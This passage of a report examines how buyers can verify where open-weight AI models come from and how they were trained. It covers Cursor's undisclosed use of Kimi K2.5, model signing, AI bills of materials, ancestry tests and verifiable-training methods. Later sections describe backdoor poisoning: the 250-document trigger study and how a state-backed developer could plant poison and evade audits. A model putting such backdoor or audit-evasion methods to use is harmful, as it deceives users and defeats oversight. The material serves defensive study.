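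Customers would also struggle to win a case about a backdoor. They would have to show that the model caused the flaw, and probably also that a careful host would have found it. Even researchers can't tell whether R1's insecure code was an accident. The case for liability is much stronger when a host passes on a file with malware that an ordinary scanner would have caught, or shares prompts it promised to keep private. Courts could judge either claim without knowing about the model's training.

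## Model signatures, AI bills of materials and the undisclosed base of Cursor's Composer 2

Customers who rent R1 from Amazon know that DeepSeek trained it, but when the American coding tool Cursor launched its model Composer 2 in March 2026, the announcement did not mention that it was built from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI in Beijing. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, sold Composer 2 under its own name and promised "frontier-level coding intelligence". Any customer with a rule against Chinese models would have had no reason to apply it to Composer 2. Cursor had more than a million daily users and about 50,000 business customers, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026).

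### How outsiders identified Kimi

A developer known as Fynn found the base within hours by routing the requests Cursor sends from the user's computer to a server through a debugging proxy, a program that displays the traffic. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that one field gave the model's name as "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The first part evidently meant Kimi K2.5, "rl" meant reinforcement learning, and "0317" looks like a date two days before the launch. Anysphere had blocked this kind of interception for Cursor's previous model, and it soon blocked it again.

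The name in the request was good evidence even though Anysphere could have chosen any other, because a company has little reason to put another developer's name on its own model where customers seldom look. According to BestHub's *Is Cursor's Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?*, Moonshot's staff also compared tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, and found Composer 2's identical to Kimi's. That is weaker evidence, since anyone can copy a tokenizer and train a new model from scratch with it.

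Anysphere admitted the connection the same day. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base" and promised to name the base of the next model from the start. Moonshot responded amicably and confirmed that Cursor had licensed access through Fireworks AI, a model-hosting company. But VentureBeat suggests that Cursor may not have met the licence's attribution rules at first.

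Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, also stressed how much work his company had added. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) and VentureBeat report him as saying that only about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base, while The Decoder has him saying a quarter of the pretraining. On the first version, if training Kimi took an amount *C* of computation, Anysphere used about 3*C* more. Anysphere's three quarters of the computation doesn't measure how much of what the model learned came from Anysphere, because reinforcement learning uses a lot of computation to generate attempts at each task and only part of it to change the weights.

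Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), released later in March, is much more open. It names Kimi K2.5, with 1.04 trillion parameters, as the base and describes the further training, first on a large collection of text, mostly code, and then by reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. Anysphere had chosen the base for its speed and its scores on three internal tests, which measured how well a model predicted Cursor's own code, what it knew about coding and how well it kept track of a program's state. These are sensible criteria for choosing a coding model, but none would reveal a backdoor. Anysphere also built the next version, Composer 2.5, on Kimi K2.5, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the data added for that version as undisclosed.

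In April the two House committees asked Anysphere to explain its choice and describe its contacts with the model's provider, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models*. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak notes that their November report did not establish that the use of Chinese models at Anysphere, Airbnb or DoorDash had led to a cyberattack or a leak. So the known harm to Cursor's customers was that they could not make an informed choice. Also, if a researcher had found a trigger in Kimi K2.5 the day after the launch, a bank using Composer 2 would not have known to test for it.

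### Signing a model

Software companies have signed their programs for decades so that customers can detect forgeries. In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, published a standard for signing models in the same way. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard, which works in four steps.

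1. The publisher computes a hash of every file *f*ᵢ in the release, including the weights, settings and tokenizer: *h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*f*ᵢ).
2. It writes a list, the manifest *M*, that pairs each file's path with its hash.
3. It signs the list with a private key that only the publisher holds: *s* = Sign(private key, *M*). The signature goes into a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
4. Before loading the model, the user checks *s* against *M* with the publisher's public key, then hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the list.

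The user has to do the last step before loading the model because of the pickle attacks described earlier. Signing the whole list also protects against poisoned chat templates, if the list includes the template.

Uren reports that DoorDash told the House committees it checks model files against cryptographic hashes. Unlike a hash, a signature also shows who published the file, but only if the user has the right public key, because an impostor can create a key pair and put "Alibaba" on the certificate.

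Sigstore, a free signing service, deals with this by tying signatures to accounts. The signer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub and receives a certificate that lasts a few minutes and links a temporary key to that account. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log, where the account's real owner can notice signatures they didn't make. To verify a model, the user specifies the expected account and identity provider, as the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show. Companies can also manage their own keys under the same standard.

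Adoption of model signing has begun, but mostly in places where few people get Chinese models. Most users of Qwen and Kimi download them from Hugging Face or one of its mirrors. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Google's Kaggle has also integrated the standard (OpenSSF, *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore*, 2025). The signing software reached version 1.0 in April 2025. The October release, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), was still labelled "alpha", though the label may just have been out of date.

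NVIDIA's examples of signed models include Meta's Llama 3.1. Users verify it with NVIDIA's certificate, which confirms that NVIDIA published this copy. They still have to trust NVIDIA that the weights came from Meta.

### A tampered copy and a dishonest signer

Suppose Alibaba signs a Qwen model, and an attacker downloads it, fine-tunes a backdoor into it and uploads the result under a similar name. If the attacker leaves Alibaba's signature in place, verification fails because the altered weights no longer match the signed list of hashes. The attacker could write a new list, but Alibaba's signature wouldn't match it, and the attacker can't make a new signature without Alibaba's private key.

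The attacker's remaining options depend on careless users. The attacker can sign the new list with their own key, which will fool users who check only that a valid signature exists, but not those who require one from Alibaba's account. The attacker can also upload the model unsigned, which works against anyone who accepts unsigned models. Many people would probably fall for this. A malicious model posing as an OpenAI release reached 244,000 downloads on Hugging Face, according to ReversingLabs, a security company that sells scanning products. Signing could have stopped those downloads only if OpenAI signed its real models and the users' software required OpenAI's signature.

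If Alibaba planted the backdoor, or somebody poisoned the web pages it trained on, the backdoor is already in the weights when Alibaba hashes them in the first step. The list describes the backdoored file correctly, Alibaba's signature is genuine, and the user's software reports that verification succeeded, just as it would for a clean model. A signature therefore gives no evidence about a developer's honesty.

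A signature might still help after a backdoor was discovered. Alibaba could not easily claim that someone else had altered the file, because the signature would show that Alibaba had released it in that state, unless somebody had stolen the signing key. A developer that expects to be held responsible for the files it signs has slightly more reason to be careful.

### What a bill of materials contains

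An AI bill of materials lists the models, data sets and software inside a product. It extends the software bill of materials, which companies use to find out quickly whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. In December 2021, researchers found a serious flaw in Log4j, a small logging program. Many firms spent weeks searching for the products that contained it, which they could have looked up if they had kept complete lists.

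CycloneDX and SPDX are the dominant machine-readable formats. CycloneDX, which the security foundation OWASP maintains, treats a model as a component of type "machine-learning-model" and has a "pedigree" field for a component's ancestors. *Minimum Elements*, a developer's attempt to map German government advice onto CycloneDX, puts the training methods in an attached model card and lists each training data set as a separate component of type "data". SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, has had profiles for AI and data sets since version 3.0 in 2024. They cover the type of model, its limitations, how its developer trained it and its performance scores. SPDX records ancestry as relationships between entries, such as "trainedOn" for a data set and "descendantOf" for a base model.

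The table shows what honest entries for Composer 2 might have looked like in March 2026, leaving aside the formats' exact syntax.

| Entry | Honest answer | How a customer could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Anysphere | The contract |
| Base model | Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot AI | A test of ancestry, described below |
| Hashes of the base files | The values for the copy Anysphere started from | Compare with Moonshot's published files, though this doesn't prove that Anysphere used them |
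| Licence of the base | Modified MIT | Read Moonshot's licence |
| Further training | More pretraining on code, then reinforcement learning | Anysphere's records |
| Data Anysphere added | A large mix, mostly code | Anysphere's records |
| Kimi's own training data | Not known to Anysphere | Moonshot's records |

Governments have spent two years agreeing on what such a list should include. The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries set out the idea in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence*, published by Germany's BSI in June 2025. The following May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for an AI list, which add to those for ordinary software. They fall into seven groups: the list itself, the system as a whole (including how its parts handle users' data), models, data sets, infrastructure, security and performance.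 The models group identifies each model and describes "how its weights were produced", in the words of Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. That description, if honest, would have to name Kimi in the case of Composer 2.

CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, also proposed new minimum elements for software bills of materials in general in August 2025. The additions included each component's hash and licence, and details of how the list was generated. The updated version, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, came out in July 2026 with the backing of the NSA, the FBI and agencies from several other countries.

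The AI elements are not mandatory, according to CSO Online's *CISA’s AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into new territory* (2026). ANSSI, the French agency, expects to revise them as the technology changes, according to its *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). Red Hat Research Quarterly describes AI bills of materials as "far from standard". In November 2026 the House committees recommended an American standard for identifying where models come from, along with an AI bill of materials to show companies and agencies which models their systems contain. Congress has not enacted any of their report's recommendations.

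### Who checks the entries

The supplier usually fills in an AI bill of materials, and generally nobody checks it. Software can confirm that all the required fields are present, but not that the entries are true. CycloneDX and SPDX record a model's lineage without any cryptographic proof of it, as Sharif points out in a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Anysphere left Kimi out of its Composer 2 launch announcement and could have left the base-model field empty too.

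Still, a required field would probably have made a difference. A company that leaves something out of a blog post risks some embarrassment, but one that gives a false answer in a contract document may lose the contract and be sued. A customer can also refuse to buy if the field is blank. Anysphere confirmed the truth within hours once somebody asked, so it seems more likely to have kept quiet than to have lied on a form. A required field might not stop a supplier determined to hide its base model.

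Each list also depends on the lists of earlier suppliers, so one omission carries through to every later list. If an airline buys a booking assistant from a firm that built it using another firm's adapted version of Qwen, the airline's list will show Qwen only if every supplier along the way passed that information on.

Sharif proposes to replace bare claims with a chain of signed statements that runs from the training data to each answer the model gives. Each statement would refer to the one before it, so nobody could alter an earlier statement unnoticed. Maruseac and colleagues similarly plan to let publishers include training data sources and hardware in what they sign. This would make it harder for publishers to change their claims later and easier to prove who made them. But a signed statement can be false from the start. If Moonshot signed a list of its training data that left out a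 thousand poisoned examples, the chain would still be intact, and detecting the omission would require evidence about the training itself.

### Testing for ancestry

A customer who doesn't trust a supplier's list can sometimes test whether one model descends from another. The best tests compare the models' weights. Because training starts from random numbers, the 17th unit in a layer of one model has no relation to the 17th unit in the same layer of a model trained separately. A derivative begins as a copy, so its 17th unit usually still resembles the base model's.

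Sally Zhu and colleagues at Stanford turned this into a statistical test in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). The tester measures how similar the matching units of two models are, then shuffles the units of one model many times and measures again. Shuffling makes no systematic difference if the models are unrelated. With *m* shuffled copies, of which *k* are at least as similar as the original, the chance of a result this extreme from unrelated models is at most

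*p* = (1 + *k*) / (1 + *m*)

If none of 999 shuffled copies matches as well as the original, *p* is 1 in 1,000. The tests identified every related pair among the 210 possible pairs of 21 open-weight models, and they still worked when one model had gone through a lot of further training.

A supplier could defeat this simple version by reordering the model's units before release, which doesn't change its answers as long as the connections move too. The researchers developed a second test that first works out which units correspond. It no longer gives an exact probability, but it withstood this kind of disguise and could recognise parts of a larger model inside a smaller one.

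These results come from small collections of models whose relationships were mostly known. The tests also don't show which of two related models came first, or whether both descend from a third, so an investigator also needs release dates or records. A model trained from scratch on Kimi's answers would count as unrelated because it would share no weights with Kimi, but it might still pick up some of Kimi's habits, as the Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers picked up R1's biases.

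The bigger obstacle for Cursor's customers is that Anysphere doesn't publish Composer 2's weights, so customers would have to rely on the model's outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić et al., 2025) tests this approach. The method is to give a model and its suspected base the same prompts, count how often they choose the same next token, and compare that with the agreement between unrelated models. If Composer 2 agreed with Kimi on 700 of 1,000 prompts, and the closest unrelated model agreed with Kimi on 500, the gap would be about nine times its standard error, far too large to be chance.

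On more than 600 models, their test found 80 to 90 per cent of the derivatives, and 90 to 95 per cent of the models it flagged were derivatives. The second figure would be lower in a search where derivatives are rare. For example, a test might find 85 per cent of derivatives and wrongly flag 1 per cent of other models. If an agency ran it on 1,000 products, 10 of which contained Kimi, it would correctly flag eight or nine and wrongly flag about ten, so a flag would be enough reason to question a company but not to accuse it.

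Composer 2 would also be hard to test this way. The models in that study had at most 4 billion parameters, and few derivatives go through as much additional training as Composer 2 did. Cursor adds its own instructions to every request, so an outsider can't easily give Composer 2 and Kimi the same plain prompt. A suspicious customer might have found signs of Kimi this way, but Fynn's proxy was quicker and produced clearer evidence.

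### What the tools would have revealed about Composer 2

| Tool | Who released it | Whether it changed since | Ancestry | Good behaviour | Composer 2 at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Yes, if the user checks the signer's account | Yes | No | No | Nothing about Kimi |
| Bill of materials | The supplier's claim | Only if it includes hashes and somebody compares them | The supplier's claim | At most, the supplier's own test results | Kimi K2.5, if Anysphere had filled it in honestly |
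| Comparison of weights | No | No | Strong evidence of a shared origin | No | Very probably a link to Kimi, but only for someone with access to both sets of weights |
| Comparison of outputs | No | No | Grounds for suspicion | No | Possibly a resemblance to Kimi |

A signature would not have helped Cursor's customers, because they sent requests to a service and never received any files to verify. Sharif notes that no system in commercial use signs a model's individual answers in a way that ties them to a particular version. Even if Anysphere had given customers the weights with a signature, the signature would have been Anysphere's. Anysphere itself could have used a signature from Moonshot to confirm that its copy of Kimi was genuine.

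The most practical remedy for a business customer is a contract that requires the supplier to name its base model and to let an outside expert compare the weights if a dispute arises. The expert could do this without publishing Composer 2's weights or showing them to the customer. These terms would do much to help an agency keep Chinese models out of its systems. An agency worried about backdoors would learn who trained the base model, but Anysphere could not answer questions about that training because it had only Moonshot's finished weights.

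## OLMo and Apertus: can published training make a model checkable?

Programmers faced a version of Anysphere's problem decades before language models. In his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that added a secret password whenever it compiled Unix's login program. The compiler also recognised its own source code, and when it compiled a new version of itself, it copied in both the password trick and the copying trick. Thompson could then delete both from the source. Anyone reading the source code of the login program and the compiler would find nothing wrong, but each new compiler would still carry the backdoor.

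The British inspectors who tried to match Huawei's source code to its equipment depended on their compilers in the same way. Programmers have since developed a partial remedy called reproducible builds. They remove whatever makes two builds of the same program differ, such as timestamps, so that people working independently can compile the source and get exactly the same bytes. If those people also build the compiler itself with unrelated compilers, they can expose Thompson's trick, because unrelated compilers are unlikely to contain the same backdoor.

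Most developers of open-weight models publish little besides the weights, which are like a compiled program. A few also publish the training data and code, which are the nearest equivalent of source code.

### What Ai2 and the Swiss developers publish

Ai2 has released training data and code with its models since *OLMo* (2024). For the next generation, described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), it released all the code, data sets, logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Those models have up to 32 billion parameters and trained on up to 6 trillion tokens. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre took a similar approach with the model described in *Apertus* (2025). Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens.

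Outsiders already use this material. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) followed Olmo 3, the latest generation, through about 40 checkpoints, starting before the first training step. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) used separate checkpoints from the later rounds of training, for models of up to 32 billion parameters.

Someone investigating a backdoor could use checkpoints in the same way. Suppose a tester discovers that Olmo 3 writes flawed code for one ministry. The tester could try the checkpoint from halfway through training, then one from a quarter or three quarters of the way, depending on the result, and keep halving the remaining interval. With enough checkpoints, ten such tests would narrow the flaw's first appearance to about a thousandth of the run. The tester could search the data from that stretch first, although earlier documents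 might have contributed too. With Qwen, the tester would have only the finished weights to examine.

All this assumes that the published data produced the published weights. A dishonest developer could train on a few extra documents and leave them out of the release. Ruling this out requires checking the training run itself.

### Why a repeated run gives different weights

The obvious check is to repeat the whole run, which is expensive. A common rule of thumb puts the number of arithmetic operations at

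*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. For the larger Apertus model this gives about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip manages perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ a second in practice, so the run would take over 4 million chip-hours, or about $9 million at $2 an hour. The largest OLMo 2 model would cost about $1.6 million. A government could afford either, but it could not do this for every new release.

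Even an auditor who paid to repeat the training would get slightly different weights, because computers round nearly every result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant figures can get two different answers when it adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. A graphics chip splits long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different chips split them differently. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the differences build up.

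Srivastava, Arora and Boneh trained the same models on three types of Nvidia chip, with the same software, data order and random seed (*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, 2024). Each type of chip produced the same weights every time, but the weights differed between types, and the gap grew during training. An auditor who retrains OLMo and gets different weights from Ai2's therefore can't tell whether Ai2 used extra data or just different chips.

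### Retraining selected segments

In 2021 a group of researchers proposed a cheaper check called proof-of-learning. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes how it works. The developer saves checkpoints, along with a record of which data came between them and the state of the training program. The verifier loads one checkpoint, trains on the listed data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Rounding means that the two never match exactly, so the verifier has to accept a small error. If *W*ᵢ₋₁ and *W*ᵢ are consecutive checkpoints and *Ŵ*ᵢ is the verifier's version of the second, the error is

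‖*Ŵ*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ‖ / ½(‖*Ŵ*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖*W*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖)

which is the distance between the two results as a share of how far the weights moved in that segment.

Other researchers soon found ways to cheat. A developer could choose "random" starting weights that are already close to the finished model. It could craft or reorder training examples to steer the weights toward the values it wants. It could also join the beginning of one training run to the end of another without disclosing the data used in the second.

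Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, designed a protocol to stop these attacks.

1. Before training, the developer hashes every example and computes the random seed from the hashes. The seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing one example reshuffles everything.
2. The developer trains and saves checkpoints at regular intervals.
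3. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint has memorised the data that supposedly came just before it. For an example *d* and weights *W*, memorisation is the average loss on unseen text minus the loss on *d*. It normally peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on *d*.
4. The verifier looks for unusually large changes between checkpoints and retrains those segments.

The memorisation tests need only 1 per cent of the data and add about 1.3 per cent to the cost of training, not counting retraining. The researchers tried the protocol on their own run of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and on published checkpoints of Pythia, another fully open family, with up to 1 billion. The tests detected separate runs glued together and invented checkpoints. When the researchers secretly added 5 per cent of different data to one segment, the memorisation tests did not detect it because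 the verifier didn't know what to look for, but retraining revealed it.

A backdoor may need far less data than that. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol cannot detect one inserted through small additions of data or small changes to the weights. Both can fall within the error the verifier must tolerate.

### Making two runs match exactly

If honest runs always gave identical weights, the auditor would not have to tolerate any error. Srivastava and colleagues achieved this by having the trainer calculate with extra digits and round after each operation. This removes most differences between chips, but a value very close to a rounding boundary can still round up on one chip and down on another. The trainer therefore logs how it rounded such values, and the auditor rounds them the same way when repeating the run.

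Both sides also hash their checkpoints. If the final hashes differ, they compare the hashes from halfway through and keep halving the interval until they find the first step where they disagree. A judge then has to repeat only that step. The trainer could cheat a little by choosing how to round borderline values, but there were so few of these that it probably couldn't plant a chosen backdoor this way. The auditor still has to repeat the entire run. The largest language model the researchers tried was a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which they fine-tuned on Shakespeare.

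Gensyn has gone furthest in making training exactly repeatable. It has a commercial interest in doing so, because it is developing a network for renting out strangers' computers. Its software makes every chip add numbers in the same order and draw the same random numbers. *Verde* (2025) reports that this slows large matrix multiplications by less than 30 per cent. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, September 2026) describes a 1.61-billion-parameter model that Gensyn trained this way on 400 billion tokens. Anyone can repeat one of its 80,957 training steps on an Nvidia chip, an ordinary processor or a Mac, and compare the result with Gensyn's bit for bit.

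A typical step took 48 H100 chips 28 seconds, so a single H100 would need at least 22 minutes. Gensyn hopes that many volunteers will each check a few steps until they have covered the run. If they have checked a random fraction *c* of the steps and the developer falsified *k* of them, the chance that nobody has noticed is

(1 − *c*)ᵏ

If volunteers have checked 1 per cent of the training steps, a developer that falsified 250 steps has about an 8 per cent chance of escaping detection. The chance rises to 99 per cent if the developer falsified only one step, although a large change in a single step would probably be visible in the published checkpoints.

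Gensyn's model is no substitute for Qwen. It averaged 25.4 on a set of standard benchmarks, against 31.9 for an OLMo 2 model of similar size trained on ten times as much text. But it is a real language model that outsiders can check exactly, and Donaghy and colleagues point out that OLMo and Apertus cannot be checked this way. Progress on the numerical problem also continues. *CertiSum* (November 2026) is about getting identical results across different machines and ways of dividing the work, in a format that uses only about four bits per number.

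*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that runs alongside the training program and doesn't rely on volunteers. It records a fingerprint of the weights and data at every step, and repeats a random 1 per cent of the steps during training. The developer can answer questions about whether it used a particular document while keeping its data private. In a short speed test on a model with 2.02 billion parameters, the software added at most 19 per cent to the training time. Liu and Sharma used a much smaller model to test attacks on the fingerprints.

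The developer controls the computers, so the certificate is only as trustworthy as the program that signs it. The researchers disguise that program's code and assume the developer can't forge its behaviour. Cryptographers have broken many such disguises. The assumption seems reasonable for academics who might exaggerate their results, but much less so for a company backed by a state intelligence agency.

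### Proving training without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof could in principle remove the need for both the volunteers and the assumption about the developer's computers. This cryptographic method shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. The developer publishes a commitment to its data and weights, which fixes them without revealing them. It then translates a training step into a huge set of equations and proves that the committed numbers satisfy them. The verifier can check the proof in moments, but producing it takes far more computation than the training step itself.

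Kaizen, the best-known proof of full training for a neural network, handled an image network with about 10 million parameters. Proving one training step on 16 images took 22 minutes according to Srivastava and colleagues, but about 15 minutes according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Another system takes under a second per step for a network of similar size, according to Liu and Sharma, but DeepSeek-R1 has tens of thousands of times as many parameters. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang argued in June 2026 that such proofs are possible for frontier models, though nobody appears to have produced one for a complete training run of that size.

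Fine-tuning with LoRA is easier to prove because the base model's weights stay fixed. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls it the natural starting point, and *VeriLoRA* (2025) claims to be the first to prove it. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), each step took about 17 to 31 seconds to prove, so 10,000 steps would take two to four days. A company that adapted Kimi could use such a proof to show exactly what it had added, but the proof would not cover how Moonshot trained the original weights.

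Liang and colleagues work with larger models, of up to 13 billion parameters. The developer commits to its finished weights, an auditor then picks some text, and the developer proves how well the model scores on it. This stops the developer from swapping in a better model for the test, but it doesn't prove how the developer trained the model. As a search for backdoors, it has the same weakness as any other set of test prompts.

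| Method | Largest model tested | Reported cost | What a dishonest developer might still hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation tests and retrained segments (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion parameters | 1.3 per cent of training, plus the retraining | Small additions, including a backdoor |
| Rounding logs (Srivastava and colleagues) | 117 million, fine-tuning only | A full repeat of the run, at 1.3 to 1.7 times the normal training time | Very little, if the auditor is honest |
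| Exact replay by volunteers (Donaghy and colleagues) | 1.61 billion, a complete initial training run | At least 22 minutes on one H100 for a typical step | Changes in steps that nobody checks |
| Certificates with random replay (Liu and Sharma) | 2.02 billion, a short speed test | Up to 19 per cent more training time | Almost anything, if it can forge the certificate |
| Zero-knowledge proof of full training (Kaizen) | About 10 million, an image network | 15 to 22 minutes per step | Nothing in the steps it proves |

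### Poison in the published data

If one of these methods worked perfectly on OLMo, an auditor would know that the published data and code had produced the published weights. But if the data contained poisoned documents, the verified model would still have a backdoor. Unlike Thompson's backdoor, which was missing from the source code, this one would be in the published data, but reading all 6 trillion tokens at 250 words a minute would take one person over 30,000 years.

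*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a model. The researchers, from UK AISI, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and several universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, including all the largest, were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. The other half were smaller models trained on either half or twice as many tokens per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens.

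The researchers wanted the models to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They chose this harmless behaviour because they could measure it without further training. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

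The researchers found much the same pattern in smaller experiments with other behaviours. They taught a Pythia model to switch from English to German, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. In the Llama experiment, the result depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

This result is strong evidence against the idea that a huge training set dilutes poison until it is harmless, but it doesn't show that 250 web pages could make Qwen sabotage a ministry. Making a model write subtly flawed code for one customer may take more examples than making it produce gibberish, which is a much cruder change. The study did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, and further clean training gradually weakened the switch to German.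 Backdoors did survive such later training in the pretraining experiment described earlier, but those models had at most 4 billion parameters. The largest OLMo 2 model also trained on nearly 200 tokens per parameter, far more than the models in the study.

Souly and colleagues also put the documents straight into the training data. An outside attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters, which may well remove a page that ends in random tokens. Getting text onto the web is much easier than getting it past the filters. The paper cites an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text, which would be far more than 250 documents.

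A developer working for a state has no filters to get past and can add as many documents as it likes. The result still matters in this case because it shows how few poisoned documents there might be for an auditor to find. Gensyn's data set has 332 million documents, so 250 would be about one in 1.3 million. The developer could post the poisoned pages on the public web, collect them along with its other data and publish the whole data set. If somebody found them later, it could plausibly claim to be the victim of an attack.

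Published data still helps defenders. Anyone who suspects a trigger can search the data for it, and anyone who finds poisoned pages can train a smaller model without them to see whether the behaviour disappears. The developer also can't take back what it has published, so it runs a risk for years. But a search works only if the trigger is in the text. Souly and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which researchers taught a model to respond to particular prompts that never appeared in its training data.

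Training on text written by other models leaves another gap. The reasoning versions of Olmo 3 learned partly from answers by QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model whose own training data is secret. Anyone can read those answers, but that isn't enough if hidden traits can pass between models through harmless-looking text. Similarly, reading the source code of Thompson's new compiler wouldn't reveal its backdoor, because the old compiler that built it had inserted the backdoor.

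### Whether DeepSeek or Alibaba would agree

DeepSeek could probably let inspectors check at least part of its training. It reported that V3, the base of R1, took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train, so repeating 1 per cent of the run would cost about $56,000 at $2 an hour. The inspectors would need the data, its order, the code and enough checkpoints, which DeepSeek may not have kept. It can't make exact rounding logs or certificates for a run that has already finished.

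The later stages of training would be harder to check. R1 learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own training material during training. Choi and colleagues' protocol does not apply to this stage because the developer can't commit to data that doesn't exist yet. Gensyn's audit covers only the initial training on text.

Technically, a developer could let a verifier check its training while keeping the data and weights secret. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, suggests running the checks on a computer cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The verifier would see only hashes and results. It would learn whether the declared data produced the model, but could not look for poison in the data unless the developer allowed some kind of search.

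Getting developers to agree is a bigger problem. There is no public sign that DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot has offered foreign inspectors this kind of access. All three would have to worry about competitors and copyright claims over their data. Their records might also settle the accusation that Chinese developers trained on American models' outputs, and only an innocent company might welcome that. The Chinese government would presumably want a say as well. Leading American developers don't publish their training data either, so a Chinese company could reasonably object to going first.

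Huawei, which had equipment to sell to British operators, opened its source code to British inspectors. Alibaba earns nothing directly from a ministry that downloads Qwen for free, so the ministry has little to bargain with. Large customers of Alibaba's cloud, or a government that made inspection a condition of public contracts, would have more leverage. They could start by asking for the data and records from the coding part of the fine-tuning, which would be much smaller than the full training set and is an obvious place to plant flawed code.

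## How companies and agencies decide which models to approve

Few companies or governments can wait for Alibaba or Moonshot to open their training records, so those that want to use Qwen or Kimi have to write approval rules without seeing those records. Some rules depend on where prompts are sent, others on who made the model, and a few on what the model is allowed to do.

### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

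The fullest public account of American companies' practice comes from the two House committees that investigated Chinese AI in 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee says they obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor, and reviewed internal evaluation records. The companies had good reason to describe their precautions favourably. Uren reports that all three said they choose models for performance, cost, latency (how quickly a model responds) and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones through an API, though the committees did not calculate the cost of self-hosting.

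Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on the servers of US-based providers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). An assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and a fine-tuned model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility". Jones reported that Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had called Qwen "fast and cheap".

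American hosting keeps the conversations away from Alibaba, which matters because Airbnb knows where millions of people are staying. Airbnb still has to worry about bad answers. At 330,000 uses a day, a fault that appears once in 100,000 uses would occur about three times a day. Airbnb can correct a wrongly refused refund, but a fault would be much more serious if the assistant could, without a person's approval, change the bank account that receives a host's earnings.

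DoorDash has used more models. It told the committees that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. It said it had approved 25 Chinese model families and put them to real use, leaving out of the count any that had cost less than $5,000 to run. *House lawmakers are pressing DoorDash to explain its use* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the committees had written to the company in July about its use of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

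The $5,000 threshold is a reasonable way to count models, but it would be a poor way to decide which ones need a security review. A company might spend $500 on a small model that writes a few database queries for its payment system and $50,000 on one that describes restaurant menus, yet the first could do more damage.

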